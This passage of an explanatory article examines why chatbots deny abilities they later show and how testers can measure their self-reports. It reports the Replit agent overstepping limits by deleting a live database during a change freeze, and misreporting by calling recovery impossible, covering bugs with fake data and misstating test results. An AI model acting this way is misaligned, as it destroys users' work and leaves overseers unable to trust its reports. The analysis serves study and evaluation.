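# Chatbots that deny abilities they later show, and what this means for trust

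## What counts as denying an ability and then showing it

People often ask AI chatbots what they can do, and the answers are sometimes wrong. A chatbot may say that it cannot search the web, make an image or restore a deleted file, and then do it a few minutes later. Often the denial was a plain mistake, though the reversal looks like a lie or a malfunction. Sometimes the denial was accurate and the later success does not contradict it, because the product changed in between or because the question and the answer used "can" in different senses.

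In a well-known case, Jason Lemkin posted on July 18, 2025 that a coding agent had deleted his app's live database during a freeze on all changes. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, was making the app on Replit, a platform where users describe the software they want and the agent writes and runs it. The database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, did not cover databases, that recovery was "impossible in this case", and that it had destroyed every version of the data. But "the rollback did work", Lemkin wrote in a post reprinted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

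### Who reported what

Nearly everything known about the conversation comes from Lemkin. He posted screenshots of what The Register said "appear to be" Replit messages, but The Stack pointed out that he didn't post the exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Accounts of the recovery also differ. Beatrice Nolan wrote in Fortune that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a news report reproduced on a Universidad de Alicante blog, credits Replit. The two accounts may be compatible, since a customer who presses a rollback button relies on the company's backups.

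Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on July 20. He called the deletion unacceptable and said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs" (quoted in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*). He added that Replit kept backups and that restoring a whole project took one click. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), published in May, before the incident, is good evidence that he was right about the feature. It appeared on the blog of Neon, the database company whose technology Replit used, and explained that each saved checkpoint held the state of the database as well as the code, and that the history typically reached back up to seven days.

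We can only infer whether the agent lied, because a lie requires the speaker to believe the statement is false and intend to mislead. Lemkin himself wavered in a post reproduced in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, where he asked why Replit had "lied" and, in the next sentence, why it did not know how the feature worked. SaaStr lists deception and missing documentation as separate problems, but then counts access to the documentation as a direct remedy for the deception. That remedy would fix the problem only if the agent had answered falsely out of ignorance.

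The case for calling the denial a lie rests on Lemkin's reports that the agent had also covered up bugs with fake data and misreported the results of a test that week. But going by the order of his posts, the agent had already admitted to the deletion when it said a rollback was impossible, so it is hard to see what the denial would have concealed. The admissions are also poor evidence of motive. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" came from the same text generator as the false statement about rollback, and nobody has verified it.

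### Models, assistants and chance

The "I" in a chatbot's "I can't" may refer to the model or to the assistant. The model is the trained neural network that generates the text. Its developer first trains it on large text collections and then puts it through post-training, which shapes how it answers and what it refuses. The assistant is the product a person uses, which consists of the model and its instructions, tools, settings and interface. Lemkin's agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. Neither model contains a rollback feature. Replit built the feature into its product, so the same models in another company's product would not have had it.

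Tools and the system prompt matter especially for an assistant's statements about its abilities. A tool is an outside function, such as web search or image generation, that the model can call. The model writes a request in a set format, a program carries it out, and the result comes back as more text for the model to read. The system prompt is text that the operator (here Replit) places before the conversation. It may state what the assistant is and what it can do. If it doesn't, the model has to answer from what it learned in training.

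The same assistant can also give different answers to the same question. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a program turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Suppose that after the word "I" the only candidates are "can", with a score of 2, and "cannot", with a score of 1. Each candidate's probability is usually proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score divided by a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, "can" has a probability of 73% and "cannot" 27%, so ten new conversations would produce about three denials, even with no change to the product. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are 88% and 12%. Once the model has written "cannot", it continues from that word, so the rest of the answer will tend to give reasons for it.

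Earlier text in a conversation also shifts the scores. The model receives a different input when a question about rollback follows a long argument over deleted data than when the same question opens the conversation.

### What "can" can mean

A single success or failure at a task doesn't settle whether a model has the skill. Philosophers have long held that a woman can swim if she would swim were she to try, so she keeps the ability while she sits on the beach. Applying this idea to a model requires a substitute for "trying" that assumes nothing about intentions. One workable substitute counts an output as an attempt at a task when the best explanation of the output is that it was aimed at that task. A model then has the skill if its attempts reliably succeed under some set of background conditions, such as a way of wording the prompt or sampling tokens.

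A refusal is no evidence of a missing skill, because the chatbot hasn't attempted the task. A correct output can also fail to show a skill. Suppose a chatbot denies being able to read old handwriting, then gives the right date for a scanned letter. If the file name also contains the date, the chatbot may have read only that. To check, a tester can put a letter with a different date under the same file name, which should change the answer, and rename the file without changing the letter, which should not. A chatbot that fails this check has not shown the ability it denied, so its denial may have been true.

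*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a machine learning paper, uses a similar but quantitative definition. A model has a capability if its average performance, over many questions and phrasings, stays clearly above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. The paper separates latent capabilities, which a better prompt or some steering of the model can bring out, from absent ones, which need further training. Latent capabilities naturally lead to reversals, in which a chatbot says "I can't" and then does the task when the user rephrases the request.

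All this concerns what the model could do under some set of conditions, but a user has only her current ones. A model that could restore her database if somebody connected the right tool cannot restore it today. So for an assistant, "can" also depends on whether the operator has connected the tool, whether the user's account includes it, and whether the operator or the model's developer permits the action, since either may forbid something that the model has the skill and tools to do. Account plans can change the correct answer even when the model is the same. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, a Core subscriber can restore a live database to any moment in the past seven days, and a Pro subscriber to any moment in the past 28. If both asked to restore data from two weeks ago, an accurate assistant would tell the Core subscriber no and the Pro subscriber yes.

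Finally, whether a denial is wrong depends on how reliably the model can do the task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats capability as the probability, *P*, that the model solves a given task on a given run. If *P* is practically zero, the task is out of reach. If *P* is above some threshold, the model can do it reliably. Between the two, a correct answer may be a lucky guess. The right threshold depends on what is at stake. Someone who wants a limerick may accept a good one half the time, while someone restoring customer records will want near certainty. For a task with *P* = 0.3, "I can't do that" is a fair answer by most standards. Yet over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A persistent user will therefore almost certainly see the assistant do what it said it couldn't, even though its denial was not much of an error.

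*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against concluding from one failed test item that a model lacks a capability. The failure can also come from chance variation in the model's output, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answers.

An assistant makes a false denial when it says "I can't" about something it can do with the same model, system prompt, tools, account and permissions, and in the same sense of "can". The opposite error is a false claim, in which the assistant says "I can" or "I did" about something it cannot do or did not do.

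### Five ways to say no and then do it

A denial can be true when it is made and outdated a few days later, because the product has changed. Replit's release notes headed *July 4, 2025* announced web search for its agent. Five weeks later, Replit (2025) listed the "full rollout" of image generation. If the agent told a user on July 3 that it could not search the web and then ran a search on July 5, it did not contradict itself, because the user was dealing with two different versions. "Full rollout" also suggests that some customers had image generation before others, in which case two people asking on the same day could have received opposite but correct answers.

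Sometimes the assistant stays the same but the meaning of "can" changes. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, a rollback currently leaves the database alone by default. The user can tick an option to include the development database, the copy used for building and testing. The production database, which holds the live data, needs a separate procedure. So the true answer to "Can a rollback bring my data back?" may be "no" or "yes", depending on which database and settings the speaker means. Replit's agent also says it has no access to the internet, often enough that the company's help pages address whether this is normal. The explanation begins with the sandbox, a closed-off environment in which the agent works while it builds and edits. A user who has just watched a web search will naturally think the agent means the whole product. Such answers can mislead badly, but the contradiction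 disappears once somebody explains the two meanings.

A stable error is different because the denial is false. Suppose an operator adds an image tool to an assistant but doesn't mention it in the system prompt, and the model's training text predates the change. The assistant might then answer "I can't make images" in every conversation. A newcomer describes a similar problem in the Replit forum thread *Agent doesn't know about Replit*. They spent $9 on clarifying questions because the agent's directions didn't match the current interface, where the "deployments" pane had been renamed "Publishing". Asking more questions doesn't help much with such an error, because the assistant keeps giving the same wrong answer.

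An assistant that wrongly says it can't make images is still consistent, because its statement conflicts with the facts and not with another of its statements. If the user then gets it to make an image, its actions conflict with its words, but it has still made only one claim about its ability, however often it repeated that claim. Its statements conflict with each other only if it also claims the ability, either outright or by presenting the finished picture as its own work.

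When that happens under unchanged conditions, the assistant has given an inconsistent self-report, meaning that it has contradicted itself about the same ability. The clearest example is the assistant from the arithmetic above, which answers "yes, I can" in seven fresh conversations and "no, I can't" in three. Without testing the ability, an observer can tell that some of these answers are wrong, but not which ones.

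Real conversations are rarely this clear-cut. In another forum thread, *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user complains that the agent keeps treating the development and production databases as one, although the user had documented the separation every way they could. When the user challenged it, the agent replied that the user was right. The agent contradicted itself, but the user's correction had become part of its input by then, so the conditions were not quite the same. The contradiction was also about the layout of a project rather than an ability. According to SaaStr, the single shared database that the agent wrongly assumed was the normal arrangement on Replit until the company separated the two after Lemkin's loss.

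The last possibility is that the assistant had the ability throughout and used "can't" to mean "won't" or "may not". For example, a user asks for a speech in the voice of a living politician, and an assistant whose post-training discourages imitation replies, "I can't do that." The user explains that the speech is for a parody, and the assistant writes it. Taken literally, the first reply was a false denial, but people often use "can't" to report a rule, as when a shop assistant "can't" give a refund without a receipt. On that reading, the user's explanation made the request acceptable under the rule. The reply is an inconsistent self-report only if the assistant also says, under the same conditions and in the same sense, that it can write the speech.

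### Where the Replit case falls

The assistant probably did not change between the denial and the recovery. The rollback feature had covered databases since May, and Lemkin reported the successful rollback before Masad announced any repairs on July 20.

When an agent says that something cannot be done, it may mean that it cannot do it or that the product cannot. The agent's statement was wrong about the product in July 2025, because development and live data shared one database and Replit's own quick-start guide, which The Stack quoted, listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Today the statement would be partly right, since an ordinary rollback does not touch the live database. Nothing published shows that the model had a tool for starting a rollback, and a person recovered the data, either Lemkin or somebody at Replit. Had the agent written only "I cannot restore this",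 it might have been correct about itself and wrong about the product. Lemkin's paraphrase suggests that it made the broader, false claim that the feature did not support databases. The product, rather than the agent, later did what the agent had said could not be done.

That leaves a false denial, most likely an error that would have recurred. Missing documentation tends to produce the same mistake each time, and Masad's planned fix, as quoted in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), was to force the agent to search Replit's documentation. Still, nobody has published a repeated test, and one wrong answer could have been chance. Masad's explanation may also be incomplete, because the agent may have had a way to look up the answer. The quick-start guide was public, and Replit had given its agent web search two weeks earlier, though it is unknown whether Lemkin's session had it switched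 on.

Nothing suggests that the agent had a rule against rollbacks and was expressing it as an inability. In the published excerpts, the agent also never says before the recovery that a rollback would work. On the available evidence, its "I can't" was therefore not an inconsistent self-report, though the unpublished parts of the conversation could change that. A new test could not settle the question because the agent has since changed. Replit gave it access to the company's full documentation on August 1, 2025, as Palmer (2025), Replit's head of developer relations, announced.

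## Where a chatbot's statements about its abilities come from

When a user asks a chatbot "Can you make an image?", the model receives the question at the end of a longer text that contains the system prompt, descriptions of any tools and the conversation so far. It then generates its answer token by token. Nothing in this process checks whether an image generator exists and works. The chatbot gets that information only if the model calls the tool and the call returns a result or an error message.

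According to OpenAI's undated help page *How to Ask ChatGPT About Its Features*, ChatGPT can describe its abilities from the current chat setup, but it can't run diagnostics on itself or predict whether a tool will work before trying it. So when ChatGPT writes "There seems to be an issue with tool access", it hasn't inspected anything. OpenAI attributes such statements to ChatGPT reasoning "based on the conversation so far". It advises users to ask for the action itself rather than ask whether ChatGPT has access to it.

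The question "Can you make an image?" calls for a sentence about the chatbot, while "Draw a lighthouse" calls for a request to an image tool. A model can answer the question incorrectly and still make the tool request correctly, so a chatbot can deny an ability and show it a minute later.

A chatbot's wrong answer about its abilities can come from old training text, post-training, a faulty description of its tools, earlier turns in the conversation or chance.

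### Text about older chatbots

A model's main training text ends at some date, so anything it contains about chatbots describes earlier ones. If a developer adds image generation to a finished model, that text will contain plenty about text-only chatbots but nothing about the new product.

Experiments suggest that text about AI shapes how a model plays the part of an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes training models of 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of text, then asking them how an AI assistant would act in high-stakes situations. It reports that adding documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%. The questions were about conduct, so applying these results to statements about abilities is an extrapolation.

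Models' descriptions of themselves also seem fairly generic. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions of their own behavior with what they did on nine evaluations. The correlation was 0.04 when the models were asked directly, and 0.24 when they also saw the exact test items. When they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" and shown the same items, their answers correlated just as well with their actual behavior (0.28). If answers about abilities draw on the same general picture, a chatbot's answer to "Can you make an image?" describes the typical chatbot, and will often be wrong for a product with a new or unusual feature.

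A chatbot can also claim an ability it lacks. When Google launched its Bard chatbot in 2023, Al-Sibai asked it whether it could generate images (*Something Extremely Goofy Happens When You Ask Google’s Bard AI*). Bard replied, "Yes, I can generate images for you," although it produced only text.

The correct answer to whether a text model can make images has also changed. In *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, Willison (2026) had Google's Gemini 4 Neon design a poster about the kākāpō, a flightless parrot. The model drew it by writing SVG, a format that describes a picture in code. A model that outputs only text can therefore make some kinds of image without an image tool, and "I am a text model, so I can't make images" no longer follows. Older training text mostly assumes that text models can't make images.

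### Disclaimers from post-training

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, wrongly predicted that models would pick up the phrase "As an AI language model" from the web, where it is common in chatbot transcripts. The study examined two families of models and counted phrases in four bodies of text. The older family, Pythia, learned from the Pile, which was assembled before chatbot transcripts were common and does not contain the phrase. The other three relate to OLMo 2, whose developers published each stage of its training. They are Dolma, a huge collection that approximates the text OLMo 2 was first trained on, and two sets of post-training data, one of example dialogues and one of pairs of better and worse answers.

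| Occurrences per billion tokens | Dolma | Example dialogues | Answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have access" | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 366 | 106 | 165 |

"I don't have access" is the closest of these phrases to a denial about tools. It rises less steeply than the AI phrases from the web text to the post-training data because people also write it about ordinary things, and the counts don't show what the writer lacked access to. Still, "I don't have time" is more common than "I don't have access" in the web text and much rarer in the post-training data, so refusals are clearly worded differently in the post-training data.

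After four trillion tokens of initial training, OLMo 2 referred to itself as an AI in 1.8% of its continuations, and after a further 0.65 billion tokens of example dialogues, it did so in 31.1%. The rate depends heavily on the formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak. When Šekrst removed this formatting, the finished model's rate fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. Chat products add it automatically, so ordinary users always see the model in the setting where it is more likely to call itself an AI.

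Šekrst studied small models, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and asked about consciousness, so the numbers say nothing direct about image tools in a commercial product. But it's easy to see how the same process would produce a false denial. Somebody writes an example dialogue for an assistant that has no image tool, in which the right answer is "I cannot create images". The model learns the answer, and a year later the company connects an image tool. (Post-training data also contains refusals on policy grounds, often in similar words.)

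A chatbot's disclaimer can be correct without coming from self-examination. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) points out that a model may accurately call itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developer trained it to. Lindsey counts a self-description as grounded only if it would change when the thing it describes changed. A memorized "I cannot create images" is not grounded, because it would stay the same after the operator connected an image-generation tool.

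### The system prompt and the tool list

A model can use its tool list to answer questions about its abilities correctly. If the operator connects an image generator, the input normally includes a description of it, which can change the model's answer about whether it can make images. A model that reads a description such as "creates a picture from a text prompt" has good grounds to say that it can.

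This works only as well as the description. An operator may give the tool a vague name that the model doesn't connect with the question, or leave an outdated line in the system prompt that calls the assistant text-only. The product may also send image requests to a separate model, so the model that answers the question may have no image tool in its list. Its "I can't" would then be true of the model but false of the product, much like the rollback denial in the Replit case. The model makes the opposite error, claiming an ability it lacks, when the list includes a tool whose service is down or for which the user's account has run out of credit. Because the whole list is part of the input, tools unrelated to images can also change the answer.

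OpenAI says ChatGPT can tell users which features are active in a conversation, and on the same page explains what to do when ChatGPT keeps treating an available feature as unavailable. Both can be true because a model with accurate information in its input may still repeat a disclaimer it has learned.

### Earlier turns

Once a chatbot has answered "I can't make images", that sentence is part of the input for its next answer. Speakers in written conversations mostly stay consistent, so a model trained on such text will tend to score agreement with an earlier statement higher than a reversal. This is presumably why OpenAI recommends starting a new chat when ChatGPT seems confused.

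OpenAI also suggests typing "You now have access to memory." If this works, it works by adding a claim to the input. A user whose account had no memory feature could type the same sentence, and ChatGPT might then falsely confirm that it would remember.

A single statement in the prompt can change how often a chatbot denies having an inner life. Šekrst asked OLMo 2 ten questions about inner life, with 25 samples each. The model denied having an inner life 58.8% of the time when asked plainly, and 92.0% of the time when it was first told that it had none.

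The evidence that one refusal makes further refusals more likely is more mixed. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often nine models complied with a small request after different opening turns. When a model had just refused a large, unrelated request, compliance fell in seven models and rose in two. But compliance fell in all nine when the model had answered the opening turn normally, so the presence of an earlier turn may matter more than whether it contained a refusal. When the model had refused a larger version of the same request, compliance was higher than in either of those conditions. Models might decline these requests on principle, so the results are only indirect evidence about statements like "I can't make images". They suggest that a user who hears "I can't" may do better by asking for something smaller than by changing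 the subject.

### Chance

Random sampling can reverse a chatbot's answer even when the wording and the history stay the same. Šekrst asked OLMo 2 "Are you conscious?" 25 times and got "no" 23 times and "yes" twice. At those rates, two people who each asked once would get opposite answers about 15% of the time.

Wording had a larger effect. When asked for a one-word answer with no hedging, the model said no 15 times and yes nine times. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it gave six denials and 19 assertions. A user who rephrases "Can you make an image?" and gets a different answer can't tell from one try whether the new wording or chance caused the change.

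### Complaints from users

Public complaints show that such denials happen in real products, but not how often, since people rarely post about a chatbot that described its abilities correctly.

In *Using Gemini Nano Banana AI to generate an image*, a thread on Google's AI developer forum, a user called BearBaby described repeated failures to generate an image on December 2 and 3, 2025, a day or two after activating a paid plan. Google's Gemini chatbot has an image mode that runs a generator called Nano Banana. BearBaby had selected that mode, but Gemini replied that it was "an AI text model" and could not "directly output a final image file", then offered a layout and some copy for a designer.

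The reply sounds like a learned disclaimer. But BearBaby also complained of being forced back into a text-only mode, so a model without the image tool may have been answering truthfully. The request may also have contributed, since it was for a "promotional DM", apparently a direct-mail flyer, and gave the event's details without using the word "image". Chance alone is a less likely explanation, because the problem kept coming back.

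BearBaby then asked Gemini about the fault and took its reply as an admission of "a serious structural failure of the system". Like the Replit agent's admissions, the reply is poor evidence, because Gemini generated it from a conversation that already included the user's complaint.

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. In *Cursor lying in my chats*, an undated post on its forum, a user quotes the assistant as saying that it was "an AI language model" and did not have the ability to "create, modify, or delete files". But the assistant edited the files when the user asked for changes to the code. The wording of the denial is close to the phrases that Šekrst counted. The user blamed recent updates. The post doesn't show that the model, mode and tools were the same both times, so the denial may have come from a chat without editing tools, in which case it was correct.

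In a third case, the denial came second. Surge AI, a training-data company, collected the account of a teacher who wanted Gemini to put text into a Word document. Gemini gave her a link to a file that didn't exist. When she then asked it directly to create a Word document, it said it couldn't, which may well have been true.

### A default "can't answer" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence about what happens inside a model when it produces "I can't" comes from a study that Anthropic published in March 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, its website for research on the inner workings of models. The researchers broke the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku into "features", recurring patterns that correspond to recognizable things, such as a famous person or an unfamiliar name. They traced which features strengthened or weakened others, then turned some of them up or down to see whether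 the answer changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

Michael Batkin is an obscure name. When asked which sport he plays, Haiku apologized and said it could find no definitive record of him. Features related to sports promoted naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that are active for chat-formatted prompts in general drove this group, which suggests that Haiku declines by default unless something switches that default off. For Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers switched it off, and Haiku replied "Basketball". Without the chat formatting, Haiku completed a sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball", evidently a guess.

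The interventions mostly fitted this account. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened them on the Jordan question, the model sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But the changes had to be much larger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

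As a rough simplification, Haiku has a default push toward declining, which familiar names and topics weaken, and it declines when what remains of that push is stronger than its push toward giving an answer. This is unreliable because the weakening depends on whether the name is familiar, while the user cares about whether the model has learned the particular fact.

If *s* is too high, the model invents an answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. The known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It also declined when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

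If *s* is too low, the model declines a question whose answer it has learned, which is a false denial. The altered Jordan prompt comes close to this, since Haiku normally answers the question correctly. The study includes no false denial that occurred without intervention, so the evidence for this half of the account comes from the interventions.

### What later studies add

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested the link between familiarity and refusing to answer in another model, Google's Gemma-4-12B, using questions about Polish athletes. Brzezinka found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates known names from unknown ones, and pushed the activity along it. Pushing toward "unfamiliar" raised refusals on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing toward "familiar" cut refusals on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero,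 and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who do not exist. Random pushes of the same size garbled the text but never produced a refusal. Changing activity along this one direction could therefore produce both unwarranted refusals and invented answers, although each group had only 42 names and the experiment doesn't prove that the model normally decides this way.

Brzezinka also found that the default is far from universal. The largest models from the three other families in the study never declined in 1,600 answers each, even though a classifier reading their internal activity could rank a real name above an invented one 86% to 93% of the time. Gemma declined more than half the time on questions about real people but only 3% of the time on questions about cities, which looks like caution about biographies in addition to any measure of familiarity.

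The model studied in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) had an internal signal that perfectly separated invented places from real ones. But when asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model overwhelmingly favored starting its answer with a fragment of that name. The signal also lowered the scores of words that begin a refusal. A model can therefore have an internal signal that a name is fake and still make up an answer.

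A model may also start to produce a refusal before the reason for it is determined. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of closely matched prompts. Each set had one unanswerable prompt (for example, a question about a fictional person), one objectionable prompt, and two harmless versions of these. In all six models they tested, the internal shift toward refusing was similar for unanswerable and objectionable prompts, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. The difference between "I don't know" and "I'm not allowed" emerged clearly only in the last layers. If that holds more widely, the reason a chatbot gives for refusing is weak evidence of what triggered the refusal. Training a model to refuse harmful requests could also make it decline ordinary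 requests more often for supposed lack of knowledge, though Son and colleagues didn't test this.

### From facts to product features

These familiarity studies all concern facts about people and places. None traced how a model answers "Can you make an image?", so it is an inference that the same circuit is involved in answering questions about product features.

It is fairly natural to infer that the chat format would activate a default "can't", which some internal sign of the ability would have to suppress. A tool that the operator added last week, with a one-line description, might suppress it too weakly, and the chatbot would then falsely deny the ability. Image generation is also a familiar topic in text about AI, so a question about it might suppress the default even in a product with no image tool. That would repeat the Karpathy error and fit Bard's confident "yes", although much simpler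 explanations would fit too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides some evidence that defaults of this kind extend beyond facts. It describes a default "No", which develops in post-training, when a model is asked whether researchers have planted a concept in its internal activity.

However, a model stores facts in its trained weights, while a tool's description is in the input, where the model can read it. Answering a question about tools may therefore be more like looking something up in a document than recognizing a name, and the familiarity circuit may be little involved. Researchers could test this by tracing how an open model answers the question, once with an image tool in its tool list and once without. If the circuit is involved, the "can't answer" features should be active in both runs but weaker when the tool is listed.

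## How to test what a chatbot says it can do

A user can test what a chatbot says about itself without access to the model's internals. She can ask whether it can do something, set it the task and compare its answer with the result. But doing both in one conversation proves little. If she asks for an image, is told "I can't", argues and then gets one, she has seen only one denial and one success, and her arguments were part of the input that produced the success.

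### A protocol

To test whether an assistant describes its image generation correctly, a tester starts by writing down everything that could change the right answer: the product, the model version, the date, the account plan, the settings, the tools switched on and, if she can see it, the system prompt. The model's name is not enough, because a company can change the code around a model without renaming the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. Since the harness could change during the test, the tester should repeat a few of her first questions at the end to check that the answers haven't shifted. She should also switch off any memory feature, which could carry an answer from one conversation into the next.

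A tester should decide what counts as success before she sees any output, since "make an image" could mean a picture file or a drawing in code. The question she asks the chatbot should describe the same result as the task she sets, and allow the same number of tries. In its tests on Python problems, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked how likely each model was to succeed "given a single attempt", then gave it one.

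The tester asks about the ability in one conversation and sets the task in a new one. In a shared conversation, a denial could influence the attempt, or a finished picture could reveal the answer. Some assistants respond to "Can you make an image?" by making one. This shows the ability but leaves no earlier statement to check, so the tester counts such replies separately, along with vague ones like "I can help with that".

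Both the question about an ability and the task that tests it need repeating, perhaps ten times each, because random sampling can reverse the chatbot's answer or turn a success into a failure. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the common practice of reporting a success rate from a single run.

The tester also varies the wording, because the result may depend on how the question is phrased. "Can you make an image?" and "Are you able to create pictures?" are close enough to count as the same question. "Do you have an image tool?" is a different question, because the product may pass image requests to another model. Mentioning the stakes could also affect the answer. Barkan and colleagues told their models that a failure after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake", which may have made the answers more cautious than those an ordinary user would get.

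When the tester grades the task, she opens the file, because an assistant's report that it has made a picture is another self-report and may be false.

Finally, the tester removes the image tool and any mention of it in the system prompt, then runs everything again. The assistant should switch from "I can" to "I can't" if it is reporting its abilities accurately, but a memorized answer would stay the same. This control also shows whether the task needed the tool.

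Removing a tool can improve performance. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions with and without a tool that the questions didn't require. Several models answered far fewer questions when the tool was available. The researchers recommend that every evaluation of this kind include a matched control without the tool. They ran each question only once per condition, so a change in the answer to any one question may be due to chance.

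With many tasks, McNemar's test can compare the two conditions using only the tasks whose result changed. If 12 tasks went from failure to success when a tool was removed, and three went from success to failure, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time.

Another control is to ask the chatbot what "a typical AI assistant" can do, as *Strangers to Themselves* did for predictions about behavior. If those answers match the ones it gives about itself, it may be describing chatbots in general. This works best for unusual abilities, because answers about common ones would match even if the chatbot were describing itself accurately.

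Asking a chatbot ten times whether it can do a task, and having it try the task ten times, takes 20 conversations. Doing this with the tool on and again with it off takes 40, which one person can manage in an afternoon. Testing 100 tasks this way takes 4,000, so the tester will need a script that reaches the model through the developer's programming interface. The results then apply to that setup, which may have a different system prompt and different tools from the consumer app.

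### Establishing what the assistant can do

Finding out what an assistant can do is harder than finding out what it says. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, criticize what they call a naive test, which gives a model one question under one set of conditions and treats the result as settling whether the model has the ability. They imagine a program that picks every token at random. By luck, it could answer any question correctly once.

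A chatbot may succeed repeatedly without using the ability being tested, so the tester should also change the task's details and check that the answers change to match.

Harding and Sharadin instead propose asking many questions under several sets of conditions and discarding outputs that were not attempts at the task, such as refusals. To test an assistant already in use, they would hold fixed whatever the user can't change, which usually leaves only the prompt to vary.

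A tester who discards refusals may have too few attempts left to judge the assistant's ability. If it refuses nine times and makes one good picture, its success rate on attempts is 100%, but that rate is based on a single attempt. The tester should report the refusals and try other wordings until she has more attempts.

The tester should also read the failed runs to see whether something other than the model went wrong, such as a tool crash. If she is studying the model's skill, she should fix the fault and run the task again. If she is studying what customers can get done, she should count the failure when customers run into the same fault.

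A chatbot's performance can depend on the prompt. Harding and Sharadin point out that models do better on many tasks when the prompt includes worked examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning. A prompt can also make performance worse. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) added a short misleading statement to a math problem that two leading models had answered correctly. GPT-5.5 then changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. A tester should therefore try several prompts that an ordinary user might write. If she wants to use the best one, she should choose it on practice tasks and score the chatbot on others, because a prompt may do best on the practice tasks by chance.

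A chatbot that fails a task ten times in a row may still be able to do it. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would fail ten independent attempts in a row about one time in 20. At the same one-in-20 threshold, 30 straight failures are compatible with a success rate of nearly 10%, and ten straight successes with a rate of 74%.

For abilities that depend on a tool, the tester can remove the tool in the control condition to create tasks she knows the assistant cannot do. An assistant with no means of sending email, for example, can't send one however often it tries. The tester needs such tasks to measure false claims of ability.

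### How the number of attempts changes the verdict

Researchers use "pass@k" for the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and "pass^k" for the probability that all of them do. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ. When *p* = 0.8, increasing *k* from three to ten raises pass@k from 99% to almost 100% but lowers pass^k from 51% to 11%, even though the assistant has not changed.

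An agent can solve far more tasks at least once than it solves every time. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research problems, reports three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the Claude Code software on 107 tasks. The agent solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 every time. If it had said "I can't" to all 107, it would have been wrong about 47 tasks if one success counts as ability, and about 14 if it must succeed every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which covers multi-stage data analysis, shows a similar gap for GLM-5.3-Flash, which solved 54% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts and 31% every time.

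A tester who has run more than *k* attempts can use all of them to estimate pass@k. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), the unbiased estimate equals the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain at least one success. For example, ten runs can form 120 groups of three. If three of the runs succeeded, 35 of those groups contain no success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 85/120, or about 71%.

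*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves consistently, inconsistently or never. The middle category is useful because it identifies tasks for which neither "I can" nor "I can't" is clearly wrong. But running each task more times can enlarge this category, since each extra run may give a result that differs from the earlier ones.

A more consistent rule is to choose a success rate in advance, such as 80% of attempts, and use the repeated runs to estimate whether the assistant reaches it. More runs then improve the estimate without changing what "can" means. Tasks near the threshold will still be uncertain, so the tester should check whether her conclusions hold without them.

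### Counting false denials and false claims

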